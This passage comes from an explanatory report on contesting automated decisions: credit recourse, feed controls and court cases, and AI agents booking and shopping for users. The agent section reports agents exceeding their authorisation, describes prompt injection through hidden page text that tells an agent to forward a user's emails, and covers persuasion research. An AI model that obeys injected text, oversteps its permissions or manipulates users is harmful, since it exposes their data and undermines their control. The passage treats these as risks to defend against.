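Ganesh and colleagues want the organisation to help keep its past advice valid. A bank that retrains its model can usually build several that are about equally accurate, and it could choose the one under which the most past advice still works. If a person's advice has a 60 percent chance of working under any one model, the chance that it works under at least one of three is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. But the bank can deploy only one model for everybody, and the best model for one applicant may not work for another. In the experiments, choosing among ten models helped most where a moderate share of the advice had worked before.

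Following advice can change the model when it is retrained. If many applicants pay off their bank debt with money borrowed from relatives, low recorded debt becomes a weaker predictor of repayment, and the next model may give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore argues that advice should still work after the model is retrained on data from people who followed it, however many there are.

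A bank could also set a deadline in its advice and promise to approve anyone who meets the conditions by then. It would sometimes lend to people it would refuse under its newest model, but it can limit the number of these loans by keeping the period short. Without such a promise, the applicant bears the whole risk of a change to the model that only the bank can foresee.

### Which advice people want

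The formulas need an estimate of how hard each action is, and researchers have mostly chosen these estimates themselves. But the difficulty varies from person to person. One applicant may find it easy to spend less but impossible to earn more, and another may find the opposite. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked 43 people which of two recommendations they would rather follow to get a loan. They often preferred the one that scored worse on standard measures, such as the size of the change. A model that learned separate weights for each person predicted which recommendation they preferred with 84 percent accuracy.

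The participants chose between imagined options, and some were recruited through other participants' networks, so the result may not hold for people who urgently need a loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), a newer study of personal advice, had no feedback from real users and used randomly generated preferences instead. Neither study followed refused borrowers to a second application, so neither can show whether recourse works in practice.

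### Whether people are owed recourse

Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that recourse is a basic good. They define it, in a passage that Karimi and colleagues quote, as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies". They say people's trust and their ability to act over long periods depend on it. Someone who wants to buy a home in five years can plan for it if a refusal comes with a route to approval, but has little reason to plan if nothing they do could change the answer. They also hold organisations partly responsible for ensuring that the advice given to refused people stays valid.

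A critic may object that recourse makes people adapt to the model without changing the model. The fictional bank rewards years in the same job, so an applicant with a bad employer has a reason to stay. The advice can also be absurd. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues list changes for a 28-year-old that include having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. That would help the applicant under the model, but it would hardly make anyone a safer borrower. Still, the list lets an outsider see that something is wrong with the model, which is a reason to offer recourse alongside a way to challenge the rule.

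Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the advice looks more neutral than it is. It assumes that:

- each change in the data corresponds to something a person can do
- the data alone show how to compare one kind of change with another
- the change has no effects elsewhere in the person's life
- the model stays the same, doesn't reverse direction (so that more income never hurts), and has only two outcomes

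Somebody at the bank has to fill these gaps, and so decides what is good for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues call this "paternalism in the name of autonomy". To decide well, the bank would need to know more about the applicant's life, which would reduce their privacy. The bank may also favor itself, for example by not suggesting that the applicant repay a debt on which it earns interest.

Listing every option would reduce this power, but it can reveal the model. From the three changes above (8,333 euros, 12,500 euros and two and a half years), anyone can work out that the weights for debt, income and years are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A lender that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to list fewer options. Disclosure is less of a concern for a company like SCHUFA, which now publishes its points.

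Lenders also worry about gaming. If the applicant borrows 8,333 euros from a brother to repay the bank, the recorded debt falls and the score reaches 8, although the applicant owes as much as before. To prevent this, the lender can check where the money came from or use data that are harder to manipulate. But the hardest data to manipulate are often facts that people can't change at all, such as age or an old default. A lender that relies only on such facts prevents honest improvement as well as gaming.

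Recourse helps least when a person can't change the deciding factor. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. For both Black students, the changes were a higher exam score and being white. The students couldn't act on that result, but it showed that the prediction depended on race. A search limited to feasible actions would have left race out and recommended only a still higher exam score. An explanation that omits race therefore doesn't show that race had no influence, so a person who suspects discrimination needs the unrestricted search as well.

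Sometimes the organisation can replace the factor that is blocking approval. In the credit card data, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording only recent defaults, so that people regain a route to approval over time. The refused applicant can't make that change, and a list of recommended actions won't include it.

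## Settings, opt-outs and switching on online platforms

Software on a news feed or video app decides hundreds of times a day what to show a person. Each decision matters too little to contest, unlike a loan refusal, which a borrower may spend months trying to change. Platforms instead offer settings that influence many later decisions at once, and users who are still unhappy can leave.

### How a recommender ranks posts

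A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what a person sees. It typically works in four steps:

1. It collects candidates, such as new posts from accounts the person follows and popular posts from strangers.
2. It predicts how the person will react to each one, based on what they and similar people did before.
3. It combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest scores first.
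4. It records what the person does and uses this for the next predictions.

Suppose a fictional video app uses this formula:

score = 100 × chance of watching to the end + 200 × chance of a like

| Video | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 60% | 5% | 70 |
| News | 40% | 10% | 60 |
| Football | 30% | 5% | 40 |

The user presses "not interested" on a cooking video. The app might then lower the two chances for other cooking videos to 45 and 2 percent, which gives a score of 49. Cooking drops below news but stays above football. The formula hasn't changed, and cooking videos are still candidates. If the user later watches one to the end and the app raises the first chance to 58 percent, the score rises to 62 and cooking ranks first again.

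Switching to a chronological feed changes more. The app shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, so the predictions no longer affect the order. But the switch doesn't change which accounts the user follows or stop the app from collecting data or using predictions to choose advertisements.

Users also send signals without pressing anything. TikTok has told them that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". But *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of real TikTok data, which found that only 30 to 50 percent of recommendations were personalised and that likes and follows had the most influence. A user who gets an unwanted video therefore can't tell whether something they did caused it.

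### The right to another feed

The EU's Digital Services Act has two main rules on choosing a feed. Article 27 requires online platforms in general to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to choose between them and change their choice at any time, and the option must be easy to reach from the feed. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

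This version doesn't have to be chronological. A video service could, for example, show everyone in a country the same popular videos. The act also lets platforms make the profiled feed the default, so people get the alternative only if they look for it.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because the option to use a feed not based on profiling was hard to find and even harder to keep on. Instagram hid the option behind its logo and Facebook put it in a different menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Users who found it were returned to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section.

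The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that a user who selects the other feed has made an active choice, and that going to a different section of the app isn't a decision to undo it. Having to choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue", which the court considered a breach of the act's ban on manipulative design. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice until they change it, and to make the option easy to find.

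Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them in about three, by 6 January 2026, though around 4 percent of users waited until at least mid-March. Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would dispute this in separate, full proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. It raised the maximum penalty from 5 to 10 million euros. At 100,000 euros a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of ignoring the order, and further delay would cost nothing more unless a court set a new penalty.

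The appeal court did not side with Bits of Freedom on everything. It thought Instagram users would understand that a small "v" beside "For You" opens a menu. It also didn't rule on the complaint that people who choose the alternative feed lose useful functions, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a claim to it. The court therefore left open whether a platform may make the alternative less useful than the default, which may matter more than where the button is.

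The order applies only in the Netherlands, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that European regulators should decide the matter. Fabbri thinks this argument is legally unsound but notes that, as of July 2026, the European Commission hadn't explained what Article 27 requires of a feed's design. The Commission has been more active on addictive design. That month it issued a preliminary finding against Meta that criticises highly personalised recommendations, among other features (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Meta has since promised changes to how users report illegal content and appeal removals, but the addiction case continues (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

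### What the buttons do

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of YouTube's controls. For the study, 22,722 volunteers shared data through a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly divided the volunteers into five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as a dislike, while in the fifth it sent nothing. Mozilla counted how often YouTube then recommended videos like the ones people had rejected.

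Engadget reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "dislike" 12 percent and "not interested" 11 percent.

According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. A person may reject one badly made video about gardening and still want others, so the similar recommendations counted in Mozilla's figures weren't necessarily all unwanted. YouTube's reply is weaker as a defence of the controls, since somebody who never wants to see gambling again has no obvious need for a variety of views on it.

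Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result. They used scripts to run fake accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or the political right, and then tried one method of removing recommendations on that topic. Pressing "not interested" removed 88 percent of these recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods significantly affected the recommendations beside a playing video.

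The two studies measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they normally would and may have kept watching videos like those they rejected. The scripts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing else. So 88 percent is probably closer to what the button can do for a very consistent user, and 11 percent to what most people got. Both sets of data are from 2022 or earlier, and YouTube may have changed its system since.

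In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's phone app. They made accounts interested in cooking, fitness or sports betting, copied each account's viewing history to several new ones, and had the copies behave differently. Because the copies started with identical histories, any clear difference between their feeds had to come from what they did next. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed if an account kept watching them, 16 percent if it skipped them, and 4.75 percent if it marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically different from that of an account with no known interests.

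The effect often didn't last when accounts started watching the topic again, as some did after 200 videos. Among those that had only skipped videos, the topic came back in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It came back less often for accounts that had used the button. Users can find that button only by opening the "Share" menu or holding a finger on the video.

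TikTok could fairly recommend more cooking videos to someone who starts watching them again. But when someone who has sworn off betting videos watches one, viewing time doesn't show whether they have changed their mind or had a weak moment. A lasting block on the topic would let them keep to their decision, and they could remove it if they changed their mind.

### Feeling in control

A control can make people feel more in charge without affecting what they see. Mozilla mentions the buttons at some pedestrian crossings, which do nothing when pressed. People who press one and then see the light turn green may well think they caused it.

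The same thing can happen with a feed. Suppose that, on average, 10 of every 100 videos a user sees are unwanted, but the number varies. After 100 videos that include 20 unwanted ones, the user loses patience and presses the button. The next 100 include the usual 10, so the button seems to have halved the number of unwanted videos, although the number would have fallen anyway.

To separate the feeling from the effect, researchers need a group whose button does nothing. With a third group that has no button at all, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

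| Group | Feeling of control, from 1 to 5 | Unwanted videos per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 2.0 | 10 |
| Button that sends nothing | 3.0 | 10 |
| Button that works | 3.1 | 6 |

Here, users feel almost as much in control with a button that does nothing as with one that works, but only the working button improves the results, because it sends a signal to the system. A company that only surveyed its users would conclude that the two buttons were almost equally good.

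People can also underestimate a control. Many of the 2,757 people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls changed nothing, although the experiment found small effects. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, those who knew the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested", the opposite of what the fake accounts had shown. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* describes people working by trial and error and forming their own theories about the algorithm. They can hardly do better, because they can't see what their feed would have looked like if they hadn't pressed the button.

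### Switching the algorithm off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76 percent were using the ranked feed, X's default, and 24 percent the chronological one.

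The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
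| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on current issues to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. Neither switch changed which party people supported.

The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after changing the setting. At the end of the study, people who had been moved to the ranked feed had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never been moved. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts its user follows, so it still reflects earlier recommendations.

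The explanation fits the data, but people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like being in control. The study also covers only X as it was in 2023. Still, an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found that a chronological feed changed what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, with no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

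A user who wants to undo a recommender's influence therefore needs more than the switch. A platform could also list the accounts the user followed because of a recommendation and offer to remove them all at once. The Amsterdam order doesn't require anything like this.

### Letting somebody else rank the feed

Users could also have a third party rank their feed. A browser extension can do this without the platform's help by scoring the posts the platform has sent on its own criteria and rearranging them before the user sees them. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used such an extension on X to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents up or down. This affected how warmly people felt about their own party compared with the other one, which neither switch in the 2023 experiment had done. The comparison suggests that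 the criteria used to rank a feed can matter more than whether it is ranked.

If a platform sends 100 posts and 60 of them are hostile, an extension can move those 60 to the bottom but can't fetch better ones. Extensions generally work in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, and about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Any change to the platform's pages can break an extension. Its maker may also be able to read everything in the feed, including private posts by friends who never agreed to this.

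A platform could remove most of these obstacles by letting approved companies supply rankings inside its app. Users might then choose between, say, a newspaper's ranking and a charity's. They would still depend on somebody else's judgment, but they could replace a ranker they disliked without losing their account.

### What people lose by leaving

Users who can't get the feed they want can close their account. Leaving is the only control that doesn't need the platform's cooperation, and the risk of losing many users gives a platform some reason to treat them well. Leaving also seems to have effects that changing the feed doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised.

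But leaving is hard. Suppose 50 members of a sports club arrange everything in a Facebook group, and each would move to another service if at least 30 others did. Nobody wants to go first, so all 50 may stay even though they would all prefer to be elsewhere. A platform can therefore keep its users without being better than its rivals.

The GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which makes switching somewhat easier. They can get the data they provided to a company in a format that other software can read, or have the company send it directly to another provider if this is technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. Someone leaving a social network can take their photos and posts, but their friends will still be on the old network. The network's predictions about them aren't data they provided,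 so a new service would have to learn their tastes again. A ride-hailing driver has more to lose. It is doubtful that the right covers the driver's ratings, because passengers wrote them, so a driver with five years of excellent ratings may have to start on a rival app without them.

Interoperability lets people on different services communicate, as they can by email, so they could switch without losing touch with friends. The first member of the sports club to move could still read the group's messages, without waiting for 30 others. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to open basic functions to smaller competitors that ask for it, but this duty doesn't extend to social network feeds. A drawback of interoperability is that a message sent to another service is also subject to that service's security and privacy practices.

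### Are people better off with the default?

Platforms have a reasonable case for ranking posts by default. Most people don't want to configure a feed. In a chronological feed, a new user who follows nobody would see an empty page, and accounts that post 40 times a day would crowd out a friend who posts once a week. People also seem to respond to ranking. On X, posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. If three quarters of users stay on the default, platforms can argue that it suits those users.

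The last step is the weakest, because people also keep a default when they don't know there is an alternative. Liu and colleagues found that 44 percent of the people they surveyed had never heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Many people evidently use a control once they know about it, although pressing a button under a bad video takes less commitment than changing the whole feed.

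More use doesn't show that people are better off, either. A ranking designed to keep people watching can do so even if they aren't later glad they watched. In the X experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed used the platform more, but switching in either direction had no significant effect on life satisfaction.

This evidence does not show that the chronological feed is better for most people. Those who had chosen it on X before the experiment were more likely to have a college education and to use the platform for serious news, and what suits them may not suit people who want brief entertainment. But a good default is not a reason to withhold an alternative that is easy to find and stays on, since people who like the default can keep it.

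No one knows how many people would choose differently. In August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to study, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. The Dutch order could provide some evidence if Meta published how many users have switched since January 2026. A better test would be to ask new users to choose between two plainly described feeds, with neither selected in advance, and ask them again after a month of trying both.

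## AI agents that decide on the user's behalf

An AI agent is useful because it makes decisions its user would otherwise have to make, but the user doesn't see most of them unless the agent reports them. This limits users' control, although an agent should be easier to control than a bank's scoring model or a platform's feed, because users give it instructions and can stop using it whenever they like.

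### Booking a flight

Suppose a traveller tells an agent: "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under 200 euros." The booking might go like this:

1. The traveller gives the instruction, which doesn't mention luggage or the time of day.
2. The traveller lets the agent use a browser, an email account and a saved credit card.
3. The agent searches some websites and not others. It finds a flight at 6 a.m. for 180 euros and one at 10 a.m. for 195 euros, and chooses the cheaper one.
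4. The agent asks, "I found a flight for 180 euros. Shall I book it?" The traveller agrees.
5. The agent enters the traveller's details, accepts the airline's terms and pays.
6. The traveller reads the confirmation and discovers that a suitcase costs another 40 euros.

The trip now costs 220 euros, while the later flight would have cost 195 with a suitcase included. The agent followed its instruction, which gave price as the only criterion. The approval request didn't help because it left out the one fact that would have changed the traveller's mind.

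Whether the traveller can undo the mistake depends on what the agent bought. People in the EU have 14 days to return most goods they order online without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover airline tickets. The traveller also can't take back a passport number once the agent has typed it into a booking site.

Agents also have biases that their users don't know about. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had several AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. They avoided products labelled as sponsored and favoured those that the store endorsed. Sellers could gain substantial market share by rewording a product description to suit the models. Human shoppers have similar biases, and newer models may have different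 ones, but someone who asks an agent for "a good desk lamp" can't tell how much the lamp's position on the page affected the choice.

### When the agent should ask

Suppose the booking takes 40 actions, from opening the first website to paying. If the agent asks before each one, the traveller will soon press "yes" without reading, probably even for the payment. If it asks only after paying, the traveller can no longer refuse. A single request just before the payment, showing the total price with a suitcase and the refund terms, would have prevented the mistake, but it would have come too late to stop the agent from sending the passport number to three websites while comparing prices.

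Users who approve an agent's requests by reflex resemble the clerk who confirms every score out of automation bias, but they have even less reason to check, since they use an agent to save time. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports that users approve 93 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. As with the police officers who followed VioGén's recommendations, a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that nobody is checking.

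More detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

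Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, but the company notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures don't show whether they interrupted in time to prevent a mistake. Watching is also becoming harder in the most ambitious cases. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

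The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35 percent of the times it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches. The traveller needed this kind of question, such as whether they would pay 15 euros more to leave at 10 and take a suitcase. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

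The study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and often labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73 percent. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be higher than 0.8 percent, because a task can involve many actions. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a task with 50 actions would have about a one in three chance of including at least one.

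Almost half of these actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version. The study therefore provides little evidence about shopping or travel, where the task is often to make a payment.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such rules, but its data show that many people switch these approvals off. A narrower rule could require approval only before payments and other actions that are hard to undo. If such actions are as rare as the study suggests, the rule would cause few interruptions.

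### Permissions a user can limit and withdraw

Approval depends on the user's attention, but a permission can work without it. The traveller could give the agent access in either of these ways:

| | Broad access | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A saved credit card | One payment of up to 200 euros to an airline |
| Data | The whole email account | Name, date of birth and passport number |
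| Duration | Until the traveller withdraws it | Until midnight |

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how to build limits on what agents can do. They argue that the system should check permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, not only when the user first grants access. If an agent tries to pay 220 euros and the user's limit is lower, the payment software refuses, whatever the agent's reasons. They also argue that people should be able to delegate a limited task, see how the agent used their authority, intervene while it is working and contest the result. They found that few documented systems reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and leave it open to challenge.

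Checking each action also protects against prompt injection, in which an AI model follows text from a website or message as if it were an instruction. A booking page might contain hidden text telling agents to forward the traveller's last ten emails. An agent with access to the mailbox might do so, but one with the narrow permission couldn't. The narrow permission wouldn't stop hidden text from steering the agent to a worse flight at 195 euros, because that purchase is within the limits.

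In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had done things they were not authorised to do. Using separate software to enforce the limits is therefore safer than relying on the model to follow them.

Withdrawing permission halfway through a task is hard. If a traveller presses "stop" after the agent has paid for a flight, the agent stops, but the airline still has the money. Some agents also pass parts of a task to other agents, which may have their own login details, as Surapani and colleagues point out. A stop button that disables only the main agent could leave another one searching or booking.

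The traveller also needs a record of the original instruction, each action, the permission that allowed it and the web page that prompted it. The software that carries out the actions should write this record, because a language model's own account of its reasons can be wrong. Hardly anyone will read a log of 40 actions after a successful booking, but the traveller will need it in a dispute with the airline or the agent's developer.

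Surapani and colleagues identify two main gaps in current designs: enforcing limits while an agent is running, and limiting what it can do by combining separately permitted actions. For example, an agent may need to read a calendar to find a free Friday and to message a hotel. With both permissions, it could tell the hotel about the traveller's medical appointments.

A limit also has to work as labelled. Two Californians sued Perplexity, an AI company, on 27 November 2026 over its web browser, Comet. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history. The addresses can contain search terms. No court has ruled on the claims, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November. Ordinary users could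 hardly check this themselves, because the setting looks the same whether or not it works.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Websites may object to an AI agent even when it stays within the user's permissions. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that its agents weren't welcome. It sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of accessing customer accounts covertly and creating security risks.

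Much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about whether an AI agent must identify itself. Programs can identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that identified its Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked it. Shops have good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is a person or a program, for example to detect fraud. But if an agent must identify itself and the shop may block it for any reason, the shop decides whether customers can use an agent at all.

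In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, which could violate a federal law against computer hacking.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depends on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses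 US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents can legally access online platforms for their users.

The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). But treating the agent as the customer's tool has a drawback for customers. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). If the customer is the one accessing the store, they may also be breaking those rules and could lose their account.

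The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

The case is still open. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the software worked, so a court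 could treat an agent that a developer runs on its own servers differently.

### Whom the agent serves

Both companies say they are protecting customers, and both have money at stake. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements. According to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*, advertising brings Amazon more than $68 billion. Amazon also has its own shopping agent. Perplexity receives screenshots of what its users see in the store.

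In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta. Constantin lists Amazon's objections, including that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app advertises restaurants to its own customers, whereas the agent's user already has an account with Amazon.

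The two companies have since discussed giving Muse access, and AdExchanger cites a report that the talks depend on search results and advertising. An agreement could give users access to more products, but it could also require Muse to show or favour products that sellers had paid to promote. Users wouldn't take part in the negotiations and might never learn the terms.

Some legal scholars want to make loyalty to the user a legal duty. In 2016 Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data somewhat like doctors or lawyers, who must put a client's interests before their own. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, develops this idea into a duty that would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. In the flight example, suppose the airline with the 10 a.m. flight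 pays the agent's developer 12 euros per booking. A loyal agent could still recommend that flight because it is better for a traveller with a suitcase, but the payment must not influence the recommendation.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's version in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't put users first while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a vague duty might delay stronger measures, such as restricting the business model. This is a serious objection to a general promise of loyalty, but it has less force against a specific rule, such as a ban on commissions from sellers, which directors would have to obey like any other law.

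Enforcing loyalty is another problem. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, such as monitoring and incentives, will work for software that decides very quickly and on a large scale. A traveller can't tell from one booking whether a commission influenced the agent's choice. But a regulator with access to the system could submit the same request a thousand times with and without the commission and compare the results, which it couldn't do with a human travel agent.

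### Influence over the user's own judgment

An agent can also change what its user wants, which affects people's freedom to form their own judgments. This concern is close to cognitive sovereignty, and spending limits do not protect against it.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested how well an AI model can change people's minds in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates with another person or with GPT-4, and compared their opinions before and after. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people.

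Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personal details in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Their three experiments involved almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructing them in how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. These methods worked largely by making the models use more factual claims, but where persuasiveness rose, the claims also became less accurate.

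The second study is far larger, so its finding on personal details probably deserves more weight. Its results also suggest that the danger depends mostly on what developers train and instruct their models to do. But participants in both studies were paid to discuss public issues with a stranger. Neither study tested an assistant that has handled someone's email for a year and is recommending an insurance policy. Such an assistant would know much more about the person, and that person would have more reason to trust it.

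Users can also hand over their judgment without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an AI model to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might lose touch with reality or their own values, or lose control of their own actions. In some conversations, Claude made firm moral judgments about a user's partner or relative, or wrote an entire personal message that the user then seemed to send unchanged. The study found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher in those about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for harm.

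Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have up to 10,000 such cases daily. The study covered one company's product and mostly measured the potential for harm, not what happened to people afterwards. It also could not show what users would have done without the model. Some would have asked an equally opinionated friend. The ratings are more worrying, because a developer that trains its model to please users may also train it to make their decisions for them.

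People can ask for advice without losing control. They let doctors and accountants guide them, and someone who dislikes shopping may sensibly let an agent choose every lamp. It is different if a person asks whether to leave their partner and acts on the answer without being able to say why it is right. An assistant could ask what matters to them and set out the options, although some users would find this annoying and switch to a more decisive competitor.

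### The case for delegating more

A good agent could also give people control they don't have now. It can read an airline's terms in seconds and report that a suitcase costs extra. It can send a company an access request, which few people do themselves, and write again if the reply doesn't answer the request.

A loan applicant might benefit even more, because an agent could apply SCHUFA's 28-day rule for credit inquiries and collect all offers within that period. An agent that spread the inquiries over a longer time could lower the applicant's score.

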